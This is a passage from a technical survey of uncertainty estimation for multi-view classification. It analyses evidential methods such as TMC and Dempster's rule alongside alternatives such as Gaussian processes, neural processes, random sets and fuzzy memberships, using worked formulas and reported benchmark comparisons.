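αₖ(x) = 1 + Nₖ · p(f(x) | k),

where Nₖ is the number of training samples in class k and p(f(x) | k) is the estimated density of that class. Suppose a class has 2,000 samples and the density at an input is 0.01. The evidence is then 20, and it would be only 1 for a class with 100 samples and the same density. Evidence also falls off far from the training data, where the density is low, whereas a direct output can take any value there.

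This formula has the right form, but Shen and colleagues point out that posterior networks train with an objective with the same fixed target. The loss pulls the total evidence towards 1/λ regardless of N, so if the dataset doubles, training pushes the estimated densities down to compensate. Shen and colleagues also found no clear practical advantage for the approach, and suggest that density models perform poorly even with a moderate number of feature dimensions.

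### Distilling many models into one

The proposal by Shen and colleagues supplies the probability vectors that Bengs and colleagues said were missing. They argue that a distribution over predictions only has a meaning if something random produces the predictions, such as the choice of training data. Their method, Bootstrap Distillation, works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data.
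2. Train an ordinary classifier on each subset with cross-entropy.
3. Record the 100 probability vectors that the classifiers give for each training input.
4. Train one Dirichlet network so that these vectors are as likely as possible under its output.

The finished network still needs only one pass per input. With more data, the 100 classifiers should agree more closely on familiar inputs, so the Dirichlet distribution fitted to them should narrow. Shen and colleagues report this in their experiments but leave a formal proof to later work. Two earlier methods use the same distillation step but get their randomness differently, one from an ensemble of separately trained networks and the other from switching off random parts of a single network.

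The result still only approximates the reference distribution that Jürgens and colleagues define, because the subsets overlap heavily and classifiers trained on them resemble each other more than classifiers trained on fresh datasets would. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such subsets is half that across fresh datasets. The random starting weights of neural networks add some variation back, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The method also requires training 100 extra models, and a TMC version would need them for every view, which gives up much of the computational savings that attract people to evidential methods.

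*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) derives uncertainty from possibility theory, which grades how possible each outcome is without requiring the grades to sum to 1. It still uses a Dirichlet distribution, but as an approximation of the result. The paper describes this method as theoretically rigorous and efficient to compute.

### Testing whether the spread is right

Ordinary calibration checks only the mean prediction, so it cannot show that a learned Dirichlet measures lack of knowledge. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter test for binary classification, called epistemic calibration. A model passes if, among all inputs given the same distribution over probabilities, the share of positive labels equals the mean of that distribution.

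Hoarau's test differs from ordinary calibration when inputs have the same mean probability but different spreads. Suppose a model gives 200 inputs a mean probability of 0.7, with a narrow distribution for 100 of them and a wide one for the other 100. If 90 inputs in the narrow group and 50 in the wide group are positive, the overall rate is 0.7 and the model passes the ordinary calibration check. It fails Hoarau's test because neither group's positive rate is 0.7.

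Hoarau proves that the condition holds exactly when the variance of each reported distribution equals the average squared distance between probabilities drawn from it and the true rate of positive labels. The expected epistemic calibration error (EECE) measures departures from this equality. It is the average gap between the two quantities across groups of inputs for which a model's members give similar predictions, weighted by group size. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of members, so most groups would be empty unless the test set is very large or a clustering method chooses the groups.

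Hoarau compared several methods on CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks that each separate one class from the rest. Two methods that randomly disable parts of a network, DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout, had low errors, while random forests did worst among the methods designed to represent a distribution over predictions. On a small artificial dataset, random forests' error fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50. Hoarau tested no Dirichlet networks, so the results do not show how EDL or TMC would score.

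Hoarau proves that in a model that passes the test for epistemic calibration, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. If such a model puts the probability of disease at 0.7, a doctor would learn nothing more from its vacuity about whether the patient has the disease. This is a problem for TMC because Han and colleagues mainly want vacuity to identify the predictions to distrust, and for that it has to add something to the mean probability.

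The test also leaves the central objection unanswered. The squared distance in Hoarau's second condition equals the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the true rate, so the variance cancels and only the mean has to be right. A network that passes would still pass if all its Dirichlet parameters were multiplied by ten, turning (7, 3) into (70, 30), because the means would not change and each group of inputs would stay together. Epistemic calibration can therefore detect errors in the mean that the spread hides, but it cannot show whether a vacuity of 0.23 should have been 0.003.

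## The case for other uncertainty models across views

Some researchers keep a separate model for each view but replace the learned Dirichlet distribution with another representation of uncertainty. They use Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training data, or networks that output sets of classes or fuzzy memberships.

A deep ensemble is the simple baseline for all of these. It trains several ordinary classifiers, averages their probabilities, and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. With several views, a designer can train a few networks on the concatenated features (an early-fusion ensemble) or one network per view (a late-fusion ensemble).

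### Gaussian processes and distance from the data

Jung, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-view Data*, give each view a Gaussian process classifier. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the rules of probability update as data arrive. Before any data, the function's value at every input has mean 0 and variance σ². A kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are related:

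k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²)).

The length scale l sets how far the influence of a training example reaches. After one example, observed with noise variance s², the variance at another input is

σ² − k² / (σ² + s²).

Suppose a Gaussian process has a squared-exponential kernel with signal variance σ² = 1 and length scale l = 1, and is fitted to one training example with noise variance s² = 0.1. The variance of its latent function is 0.09 at the example, 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Further away it approaches 1, its value before any data. The kernel guarantees this rise in uncertainty away from the training data, whereas TMC's loss does not.

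The variance also falls with more data. With n observations at the same input, it is σ²s²/(s² + nσ²), which is 0.09 for one observation and 0.0001 for 1,000. Critics of evidential learning found no such link to the sample size in its losses. The guarantee is limited, however, because the model learns σ² and l from the data and measures distance between feature vectors. If the feature extractor maps an unfamiliar photograph close to familiar ones, the variance will be low.

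A Gaussian process predicts numbers, so Jung and colleagues turn each class label into regression targets that all views share. Without shared targets, each view could learn a different hidden function, and combining them would make no sense. They encode a label as a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1 + αₑ for the true class and αₑ for every other class, where αₑ is a small constant. Each parameter α then gives a target and a noise variance:

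noise variance = log(1/α + 1)  
target = log α − ½ · noise variance.

With αₑ = 0.001, the true class gets a target of −0.35 and every other class gets −10.4. Here the Dirichlet distribution is a fixed encoding of one observed label, so no network has to learn it.

The computation required for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training samples. Jung and colleagues therefore summarise each view with 200 inducing points, which are representative inputs that the model learns. The computation then grows with the cube of the number of inducing points instead.

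### Multiplying the views' predictions

A product of experts combines the views by multiplying their densities and rescaling. For normal distributions, the precisions (inverse variances) add up:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_V²  
μ = σ² (μ₁/σ₁² + … + μ_V/σ_V²).

Suppose a photograph gives a class score a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, and a caption gives it a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Multiplying the two Gaussians gives a combined score with mean 1.78 and variance 0.44, so the more confident view dominates, as in TMC. In *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process Predictions*, Cao and Fleet (2014) say that each expert has "veto" power, because a value that is improbable under one expert is also improbable under the product.

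Jung and colleagues object that Dempster's rule ignores the predictions of conflicting views. Their own rule has a similar weakness, since the combined variance does not depend on the means. Two views that give scores of +3 and −3, each with variance 0.5, combine to a variance of 0.25, the same as if they agreed, although the class probabilities become less decisive. Combining a view with an exact copy of itself also halves the variance. Far from the data, V views that have each returned to variance σ² combine to σ²/V, although none of them provides any information about the input.

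Jung and colleagues weight each view's precision by the negative entropy of its prediction, to favour the better-informed views further. As written, this weight is negative for any normal distribution with a variance above about 0.06, so the formula needs some rescaling to make sense. They concede that the weighting is "sub-optimal".

*Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-view Data* claims that the KL divergence between the approximate and true combined distributions equals the sum of the KL divergences for the separate views, which would justify training each view on its own. But the proof in its appendix uses a rule for joint distributions of independent variables, while a product of experts multiplies densities of the same variable. Suppose that two views' approximations are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true distributions are normal with means 1 and −1 and the same variance.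 The two products are identical, so the divergence between them is 0, but the divergences for the separate views add up to 1. Separate training is still reasonable, because a perfect fit in every view gives a perfect fit overall.

At test time, the model samples 100 sets of class scores from the combined distribution and applies softmax to each. The average of the softmax outputs gives the class probabilities, and their variance, summed over classes, gives the uncertainty.

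### Accuracy under two kinds of noise

The main comparison with TMC uses the six feature datasets from the original TMC paper, with five random seeds. Jung and colleagues normalised the features, then added Gaussian noise to half of the views at test time. They averaged accuracy over noise standard deviations from 0.01 to 10 and over every possible selection of noisy views.

The appendix repeats the test with the noise added before normalising, as Han and colleagues had done, and with standard deviations up to 10,000. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for the late-fusion ensemble, TMC and the Gaussian process model (GP).

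| Dataset | Ensemble, noise after normalising | TMC, after | GP, after | Ensemble, noise before normalising | TMC, before | GP, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 95.6 | 82.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| CUB | 76.2 | 74.2 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| PIE | 67.7 | 62.2 | 91.0 | 68.0 | 80.3 | 90.2 |
| Caltech101 | 81.9 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 87.7 | 92.7 |
| Scene15 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 65.7 | 58.9 | 61.9 | 64.3 |
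| HMDB | 43.0 | 36.6 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 47.7 | 51.1 |

The Gaussian process model beats TMC in every comparison, but its average lead shrinks from 21.6 points to 4.2 when noise is added before normalising rather than after. This is probably because normalising squeezes large noise back into the range seen in training, whereas noise added afterwards can make the inputs far larger. TMC's view networks in these tests were single fully connected layers, whose evidence grows roughly in proportion to the input, so a badly corrupted view can produce more evidence than a clean one. A Gaussian process view returns to its prior variance on such inputs and loses influence. Its advantage therefore depends heavily on whether extreme values reach the model.

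Ensembles also beat TMC in several comparisons. The late-fusion ensemble beat TMC on all six datasets when noise was added after normalising, and on three when it was added before. On clean data, an early-fusion ensemble of five networks beat TMC on all six datasets (72.7% against 67.7% on Scene15, and 71.7% against 65.2% on HMDB). It also beat the Gaussian process model on three of the six.

### Neural processes: a cheaper imitation

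Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, proposed networks that define a distribution over functions, as Gaussian processes do, but cost much less to run. Jung, Zhao and colleagues, in *Beyond Unimodal* (2023), extended the idea to several views:

1. Each view has a memory of labelled training examples, divided evenly among the classes. During training, the model replaces the stored example that receives the least attention with one that it currently classifies badly.
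2. For a new input, the model measures the similarity to every stored example with a kernel like the one above and converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1.
3. With these weights, it averages two encoded quantities over the memory, a representation and a variance.
4. It combines the views' representations by precision, as in a product of experts. Each view also contributes a fallback term, the unweighted average over its memory.
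5. A decoder turns the result into a normal distribution over class scores, and five random draws give the class probabilities.

Similarities lie between 0 and 1, so using softmax to convert them to weights in step 2 would give an identical stored example at most about 2.7 times the weight of an infinitely remote one. Jung and colleagues use sparsemax, which can give remote examples a weight of zero. On PIE, sparsemax reached 95.0% accuracy and softmax 75.2%. If an input is far from every stored example, all the similarities are near zero and the weights become nearly equal. The representation is then an average over all classes, which should make the prediction indecisive.

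Distance thus still affects the prediction, but the link to the amount of data is gone. A trained network outputs the variance in step 3, and the memory has a fixed size, so a larger training set does not add stored examples.

On the same six datasets without noise, this model had the highest accuracy on five. On Scene15 it reached 77.9%, compared with 67.7% for TMC, 70.0% for the Gaussian process model and 72.7% for the early-fusion ensemble. When noise was added after normalising, it still reached 74.1% on Scene15, while TMC fell to 42.5%. The figures for TMC and the ensembles match those in the 2022 paper exactly, so they are not a new test of either method. The 2023 paper also uses only the noise protocol that lowers TMC's accuracy more.

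The precision-weighted combination helps more on some datasets than on others. According to the appendix to *Beyond Unimodal*, replacing it with a plain average lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 57.8% on HMDB but only from 77.9% to 77.6% on Scene15.

### Letting a view support several classes

*Multi-view Random-set Learning* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, that a single view may narrow down the answer without settling it. In the paper's example, a text fits both "neutral" and "fear", while a face fits both "surprise" and "fear". Evidential training rewards each view for clear evidence for one class, so a view that cannot separate two classes may learn misleading support for one of them.

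Their method restores what TMC's reduced rule removed, belief mass on sets of classes. Manchingal had already built a random-set network for a single view. To keep the number of sets manageable, Zuo and colleagues allow only single classes and selected pairs, and choose the pairs separately for each view before training:

- For each pair of classes, they link samples that lie in each other's neighbourhoods in that view's feature space.
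- They give each class a total capacity of 1, shared equally among its samples, and compute the largest possible matching along the links. The result is an overlap score between 0 and 1.
- They keep the pairs with the highest scores, at most as many as there are classes.

A ten-class view thus has at most 20 outputs. The full version of Dempster's rule then combines the views by intersecting their sets. Suppose that the text assigns 0.7 to {neutral, fear}, 0.2 to neutral, and 0.05 each to fear and surprise. The face assigns 0.7 to {surprise, fear}, 0.2 to surprise, and 0.05 each to fear and neutral. Each view slightly prefers a wrong class, but the two pairs intersect at fear, which gets 0.86 after fusion. If each view first split its pair equally between the two classes, fear would get 0.74. In this example, keeping the sets until fusion increases support for the correct class but doesn't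 change the prediction.

Unlike TMC, the method has no output for the set of all classes when there are more than two, so a view has no vacuity. A view with no information can only spread its mass evenly, which looks the same as strong but evenly divided support. Zuo and colleagues measure uncertainty as one minus the highest class probability, as one would for an ordinary classifier.

The experiments used eight datasets and five seeds, with an 80/20 split for every dataset except one that has an official split. Mean accuracy was 90.9% for the proposed method, 81.4% for TMC and 86.2% for the strongest baseline, a feature-level method. On Scene15, the proposed method reached 82.5% and TMC 66.4%. Part of the average gap comes from a dataset of 551 microbe species, where TMC scored exactly 56.76% in all five runs, which suggests that it predicted the most common class for every input. Without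 that dataset, the average gap between the proposed method and TMC falls from 9.5 points to 5.9.

The ablation weakens the case for sets more than is acknowledged in the paper. A variant that used only single classes averaged 92.2% accuracy on four datasets, compared with 92.4% for the full method. With only single classes, Dempster's rule multiplies the views' softmax probabilities and rescales them, which is the same as adding their class scores before one softmax. This variant is therefore an ordinary late-fusion classifier trained with cross-entropy, and it accounts for most of the full method's accuracy.

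Sets may matter more when views are degraded. In a synthetic three-class problem, each of two views could separate one class from the other two but could not tell those two apart. The random-set method reached 95.2%, against 91.0% for CCML, an evidential method. When both views retained all their information, the gap was only 0.3 points. But the experiment includes neither TMC nor the single-class variant, so it does not isolate the effect of the sets.

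### Fuzzy memberships and conflicting views

Duan, Sun and colleagues argue in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) that evidential methods underestimate uncertainty when views conflict, because vacuity depends only on total evidence and the number of classes. For example, TMC produces low vacuity for the contradictory pair of views described earlier.

They replace evidence with fuzzy memberships. A membership is a number between 0 and 1 that states how far an input belongs to a class, and memberships need not sum to 1. The network divides its class scores by their overall size and sets negative values to zero. For each class k, the method then combines the membership mₖ with the absence of a strong rival:

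cₖ = ½ (mₖ + 1 − max of the other memberships).

The uncertainty is the average entropy of these values, scaled between 0 and 1. Memberships of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give c = (0.85, 0.15, 0.15) and an uncertainty of 0.61.

Duan and colleagues fuse the views by averaging their memberships with weights proportional to exp((1 − u)(1 − o)), where u is a view's uncertainty and o is its conflict with the other views. They define o as one minus the average cosine similarity between the view's memberships and those of the other views. Two views with memberships (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) combine to (0.5, 0.5, 0) with an uncertainty of 0.94, so the fused result reflects their conflict, unlike in TMC.

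This model measures indecision between classes, not lack of evidence. Dividing the scores by their size solves the problem of evidence on different scales but discards the amount of evidence, so scores of (0.01, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) both give zero uncertainty. The weights also penalize uncertainty only mildly, since even a view with completely conflicting scores keeps at least 37% of the weight of a view with zero uncertainty.

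The method also handles conflict in the training data. Duan and colleagues train a network until it overfits, then train it for another 100 epochs with a cyclical learning rate and record each view's average loss. Views that contradict their label tend to have higher losses. The researchers use a statistical model to separate likely clean views from likely conflicting ones, then train a new network from scratch with less weight on the conflicting ones.

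The main experiment uses eight datasets and ten runs. In up to 60% of the training and test items, Duan and colleagues changed all but two of the views (one of three, or four of six) so that the changed views no longer matched the label. They also added noise to some views in 10% of the test items. They compared against ETMC instead of plain TMC. The table gives accuracy in percent without conflict and with conflict in 60% of items. FUML is a 2025 fuzzy method that does not filter out conflicting training views.

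| Method | Handwritten | Scene15 | LandUse | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETMC | 98.75 → 80.15 | 71.61 → 56.58 | 43.52 → 33.21 | 93.75 → 58.60 |
| ECML | 98.72 → 78.57 | 76.19 → 59.58 | 60.10 → 46.33 | 94.71 → 56.62 |
| FUML | 99.20 → 89.12 | 79.41 → 69.30 | 76.71 → 61.00 | 96.18 → 65.81 |
| Duan and colleagues | 99.12 → 92.32 | 79.46 → 71.40 | 77.00 → 64.33 | 95.65 → 66.32 |

Both fuzzy methods remain much more accurate than ETMC under conflict, and FUML already achieves most of the gain. ECML, although designed for conflicting views, does worse than ETMC on Handwritten and PIE at 60% conflict. The advantage is less clear on LandUse, where the new method lost 12.7 points and ETMC lost 10.3. ETMC may also have been poorly tuned there. Its accuracy without conflict was 43.5%, which is 22 points lower than in the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, and noise on a tenth of the test items can't explain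 so large a difference.

As with the random sets, the new fusion rule contributes little. At 40% conflict, the best variant with plain averaging reached 74.0% on Scene15 and 67.8% on LandUse, compared with 74.2% and 68.0% for the full method.

### Costs and the evidential reply

| Model | Setting that determines size, per view | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | One evidence value per class | One run | One pass, no sampling |
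| Early-fusion ensemble | None (all views together) | Five networks | Five passes |
| Gaussian processes | 200 inducing points | Cost grows with the cube of the points | One pass and 100 random draws |
| Neural processes | 100 to 700 stored examples | 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than Gaussian processes | 2.1 to 5.4 times faster than Gaussian processes |
| Random sets | Up to two sets per class | Overlap scores for every pair of classes, then one run | One pass, then intersections of sets |
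| Fuzzy memberships | One membership per class | Two full trainings and 100 extra epochs | One pass |

The main argument for evidential models over these alternatives is speed. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this advantage even though they reject evidential uncertainty, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge TMC's simplicity. The argument is strong against a five-member ensemble but weaker against Gaussian processes, which take their random draws after the network has run. Going from one draw to 100 raised test time on Handwritten only from 57.4 to 58.9 milliseconds, while accuracy on CUB rose from 85.5% to 92.3%. The matrix calculations take longer, but the published speed comparison covers only the two models by Jung and colleagues, not TMC.

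TMC is also easier to set up than the neural process model or random sets. The neural process model needs a memory size, a contrastive loss and a penalty on the length scales. Jung and colleagues chose different settings for different datasets, with the penalty varying by a factor of 10,000. Random sets require a neighbourhood analysis before training, and with 100 classes, fusing two views can require intersecting up to 200 sets with 200 others.

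TMC is not simpler than every rival, however. The single-class variant in the random-set study only adds up the views' class scores, and it averaged 92.4% accuracy on Scene15, Caltech and the leaf dataset, against 82.6% for TMC. Differences between the view networks may explain part of that gap. But a designer who wants accuracy with little computation has little reason to choose TMC over such a classifier, unless the vacuity is useful in itself.

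## What happens to uncertainty when views disagree or repeat each other

A designer who chooses TMC for its vacuity needs vacuity to rise when views contradict each other and to stay nearly the same when they repeat each other, as when two feature extractors process the same photograph. Researchers have tested both cases, but the reduced rule is simple enough that we can derive much of the answer with algebra before turning to the experiments.

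### Evidence factors multiply

The formula for fused evidence given earlier, eₖ = eₖᴬ + eₖᴮ + eₖᴬ eₖᴮ / K, does not contain the conflict C. Dividing it by K and adding 1 to both sides turns it into a product:

1 + eₖ/K = (1 + eₖᴬ/K)(1 + eₖᴮ/K).

The product form is derived here from Han and colleagues' rule. They do not state it, although a step in their proof of Proposition 3.4 already expresses the fused vacuity without C. The product form is a special case of a general property of Dempster's rule, which multiplies the plausibilities of single classes, up to a common rescaling. The plausibility of class k is bₖ + u, and dividing it by u gives 1 + eₖ/K.

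Each view thus contributes one factor per class. If Fₖ is the product of these factors over all views, the fused vacuity is

u = 1 / (1 + Σₖ (Fₖ − 1)).

No factor is below 1, so a view cannot reduce the evidence for any class, even if it strongly supports a different one. The order of the views does not affect the result, unlike in step-by-step averaging.

With three classes, the evidence (27, 0, 0) from the earlier comparison of fusion rules gives a factor of 10 for class 1 and a vacuity of 0.1. Each additional copy multiplies the factor by 10 and divides the vacuity by 10. If a view has vacuity u and all its evidence is on one class, fusing n copies of it gives a vacuity of uⁿ.

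The table extends the earlier comparison to three views. Each cell gives the vacuity, followed by the mean probability of class 1.

| Views | Reduced Dempster's rule | Summed evidence | Averaged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view, (27, 0, 0) | 0.100; 0.933 | 0.100; 0.933 | 0.100; 0.933 |
| Two copies of it | 0.010; 0.993 | 0.053; 0.965 | 0.100; 0.933 |
| Three copies of it | 0.001; 0.999 | 0.036; 0.976 | 0.100; 0.933 |
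| One copy and (0, 27, 0) | 0.053; 0.491 | 0.053; 0.491 | 0.100; 0.483 |
| Two copies and (0, 27, 0) | 0.009; 0.911 | 0.036; 0.655 | 0.100; 0.633 |

Only averaging leaves the result unchanged when every view is a copy of the same view. In the last row, two opposing views tie under the reduced rule, but counting one of them twice gives its class 297 units of evidence against 27 and raises the model's probability for that class from 0.49 to 0.91 with no new information.

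### When views contradict each other

Han and colleagues state that conflict between views raises the fused vacuity u, but this is true only in comparison with equally confident views that agree. By Proposition 3.3, u is never higher than the vacuity of any single view. For two views with a vacuity of 0.1 each, u is 0.01 when they support the same single class and 0.053 when they support no class in common. The second value is about five times the first, but only about half the vacuity of either view alone.

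Comparing vacuity across samples can therefore be misleading. Two views that support the same class with vacuities of 0.3 each have a fused vacuity of 0.09, so they look less certain than the contradictory pair, whose fused vacuity is 0.053. On SUN RGB-D, Han and colleagues set aside predictions whose vacuity exceeds their largest belief mass. The contradictory pair would pass this filter because its largest belief mass is 0.47.

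The formula can be defended because vacuity measures only missing evidence, and the disagreement is still visible in the class probabilities, which are 0.49 each for classes 1 and 2. Vacuity alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to trust a prediction.

Bezirganyan and colleagues tested whether vacuity can identify conflicting samples. They trained models on ordinary data, then replaced one view of each test sample with a view from a sample of another class. The table gives the AUROC for separating altered from unaltered samples using fused vacuity, averaged over ten runs.

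| Fusion rule | CUB | Caltech101 | Handwritten | PIE | Scene15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced Dempster's rule | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Summed evidence | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Averaged evidence, all views at once | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Discounted belief fusion (DBF) | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The formulas explain much of this pattern. With summing, vacuity depends only on the total evidence. With averaging, it is the harmonic mean of the views' vacuities, as Bezirganyan and colleagues prove. Neither rule's vacuity depends on which classes the views support, and a view borrowed from another sample usually carries about as much evidence as the one it replaces, so an AUROC near 0.5 is expected. The reduced rule does somewhat better, though its best result is only 0.72. It improves because its product terms shrink when views disagree,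 which supports Han and colleagues' statement about conflict. On PIE, all three rules gave the altered samples lower vacuity than the intact ones, which the formulas alone do not explain.

DBF separates the samples perfectly on Caltech101 but hardly at all on Scene15. Bezirganyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how confident the single-view predictions were. On Caltech101 they were confident, so swapping a view produced a strong conflict, while on Scene15 they were already too uncertain for much conflict to arise.

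TMC also computes a direct measure of conflict and then discards it. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) defines the weight of conflict as the logarithm of the normalising constant in Dempster's rule, log(1/(1 − C)), and notes that these weights add up as more sources are combined. The weight is 1.66 for the contradictory pair and 0 for two copies of (27, 0, 0). A designer could report it next to the vacuity with very little extra computation. However, the weight can also be positive when views agree. Two identical views with evidence of (5, 5, 5) have a weight of 0.62, because each splits its evidence among classes and this makes C positive.

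### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Suppose a photograph gives a belief of 0.99 to cat and 0.01 to bird, while a sound recording gives 0.99 to dog and 0.01 to bird, and neither has any vacuity. Dempster's rule discards every product of beliefs in two different classes. This leaves only the product for bird, 0.01 × 0.01, which becomes a belief of 1 after rescaling. *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules* generalizes the example and shows that bird gets a belief of 1 no matter how small the shared belief is.

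Bezirganyan and colleagues applied other fusion rules to the same beliefs. Summing and averaging both give cat and dog a belief of 0.495 each, but with a vacuity of 0. DBF moves most of the belief to vacuity, which is 0.99 at λ = 1 and 0.69 at λ = 3.

TMC cannot reproduce the example exactly, since a vacuity of 0 would require infinite evidence. Whether it comes close depends on the amount of evidence. Suppose the evidence for cat, bird and dog is (990, 10, 0) from the photograph and (0, 10, 990) from the recording. The fused evidence for bird is 10 + 10 + 100/3, or about 53, far below the 990 each for cat and dog. Multiplying all the evidence by 100 keeps the proportions within each view the same, but it changes the predicted class. Cat and dog then have 99,000 each, while bird has 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000,000/3, or about 335,000, which gives it a probability of 0.63.

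The crossover point follows from the product formula. If each view puts a fraction r of its evidence on the shared class and the rest on a class of its own, the shared class wins once each view's vacuity falls below

r² / (1 − 3r + r²),

which is close to r² when r is small. For r = 0.01, the vacuity has to be below about 0.0001, or roughly 29,000 units of evidence per view with three classes. For r = 0.1, it only has to be below 0.014, or 210 units.

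Whether a network can reach such values depends on its output function. Softplus is nearly linear for large inputs, so a network would need a raw score of about 99,000 to output 99,000 units of evidence, while an exponential output needs a score of only about 11.5. The exponential output that Bezirganyan and colleagues adopted is capped only at 10¹³, so combining it with the reduced rule allows evidence large enough for Zadeh's objection to apply.

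Very high evidence also causes a numerical problem. *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* warns that when conflict is close to 1, dividing by a tiny number with limited precision can produce unstable results. A TMC implementation can avoid this by computing the fused evidence directly from the product formula, which does not contain the conflict C. This removes the rounding error, but the fused result still favors bird.

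Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that its answer in Zadeh's example is logically sound. If both sources are fully reliable, the photograph rules out dog and the recording rules out cat, so only bird remains. This argument holds for sources that can rule classes out. But a classifier that outputs no evidence for dog has found no support for dog in the photograph, which is different from ruling it out. Classifiers also make confident mistakes.

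Huang, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Trusted Unified Feature-Neighborhood Dynamics for Multi-View Classification*, that even one contradictory source can produce anomalous results under Dempster's rule. This is too strong for the reduced version, because its factors never fall below 1 and so no view can veto a class. If three views each give class 1 a factor of 10, a single view favouring another class needs more than 2,997 units of evidence to outweigh them, compared with 81 if the evidence were summed. The reduced rule therefore favours majorities more than summing does, even when the majority views are copies of one another.

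Their method, TUNED, links views whose evidence is similar and combines the evidence along those links. In the conflict test by Duan and colleagues, TUNED lost 16.0 points of accuracy on Handwritten at the highest conflict rate, while ETMC, which uses the reduced rule, lost 18.6. Replacing the rule evidently did not solve the problem of conflict in this test.

### Repeated views in trained models

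Wang and colleagues added up to four copies of an existing view to each of four datasets: PIE, the MSRCV1 object photographs, the leaf dataset and YouTube. An ideal method would keep its accuracy, since the copies add no information. With four copies, average accuracy fell by 35.7 points for TMCEK, 33.0 for ECML, 9.7 for HOVQ, 7.5 for TUNED and 3.4 for their own method, CAFE. They report no average for TMC. They list the ECML result under the name RCML, which other papers use for ECML. The two are probably the same method, but this isn't certain because they also test a separate method called RCMCL.

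Copied views can hurt ECML even though averaging is the only rule in the table above that copies do not affect, because that protection holds only when all the views are copies. In a three-view dataset, adding four copies of one view raises its share of the average from 1/3 to 5/7. If the implementation averages step by step and the copies come last, the copies' share is 15/16, and the model almost ignores the other views. Either way, a weak view can outweigh better ones. Wang and colleagues repeated the test for every original view and found that the damage depended on which one they copied.

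Another experiment measured confidence on an artificial three-class problem. View A distinguishes class 1 from the others, view C does the same for class 2, and view B is almost the same as A. The experiment started with A and C, then added B once or twice, and compared CAFE with a baseline that averages the views' outputs. Changes are in percentage points.

| Class and measure | Baseline, B added once | Baseline, B added twice |
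|---|---|---|
| Class 1, accuracy | −0.84 | −0.42 |
| Class 1, confidence | +4.21 | +5.62 |
| Class 2, accuracy | −1.94 | −4.26 |
| Class 2, confidence | −6.96 | −11.24 |

CAFE's accuracy and confidence stayed within about 1.2 points of their starting values for every class. The baseline's confidence in class 1 rose without a gain in accuracy, and its confidence in class 2 fell faster than its accuracy.

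Averaging evidence produces the same pattern in a simple calculation. If A outputs (27, 0, 0) for a class 1 sample and C outputs nothing, the average gives class 1 a probability of 0.879, and two more copies of A raise it to 0.914. If C outputs (0, 27, 0) for a class 2 sample and A outputs nothing, the two extra copies of A are also blank, and they lower the probability of class 2 from 0.879 to 0.795. Under the reduced rule, class 2 would keep its full support because blank views have factors of 1, while the vacuity for the class 1 sample would drop from 0.1 to 0.001. The toy experiment is therefore good evidence against averaging but does not test Dempster's rule.

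Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, studied repetition without retraining. They took the evidence that trained TMC and ECML networks output for the six Handwritten views, counted one view's output eight times, and summed all the evidence. Accuracy fell by 0.37 points for the TMC networks, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and by 1.25 points for the ECML networks. On Scene15, where the single views are weaker, TMC's accuracy fell by 4.6 points and the total evidence more than tripled.

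In four of the twelve Handwritten cases, the miscounting improved the probabilities' average cross-entropy and squared error but made the total evidence worse at separating correct predictions from mistakes. A model can therefore have better probability scores even when it miscounts its evidence.

Jin and colleagues tested TMC's own combination rule in a simulation of a robot handing objects to a person, where the model chooses among five actions. Counting one of three sources eight times changed 34.0% of the predictions. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The simulation deliberately degraded most of the inputs, and the rule picked the right action only 30% of the time, so many predictions must have been close to a tie.

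Jin and colleagues group outputs that come from the same original observation, keep the smallest evidence for each class within a group, and then sum the evidence across groups. Extra copies have no effect, but the method depends on correct grouping. When they wrongly put all six Handwritten views in one group, accuracy fell by 62.6 points for the TMC networks and 7.1 points for the ECML networks. Treating different views as copies did far more harm than treating copies as different views, at least with this strict minimum.

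They also show that the evidence alone cannot determine the right grouping. Two identical evidence vectors might come from one photograph processed twice or from two photographs taken separately, and any rule that receives only the vectors must treat these cases alike. This limits CAFE, which infers redundancy from similar evidence. If two independent cameras both detect the same cyclist, CAFE will discount their evidence as if it were redundant.

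Jin and colleagues gave a vision-language model four differently worded prompts for each of five robot camera images. Grouping the answers by camera instead of counting all 20 separately raised accuracy by 3.2 points for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B but lowered it by 3.1 points for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Repeated prompts on the same image can apparently still cancel out some of a weak model's errors, even though they add no new observation.

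### The reply that Dempster's rule assumes independent views

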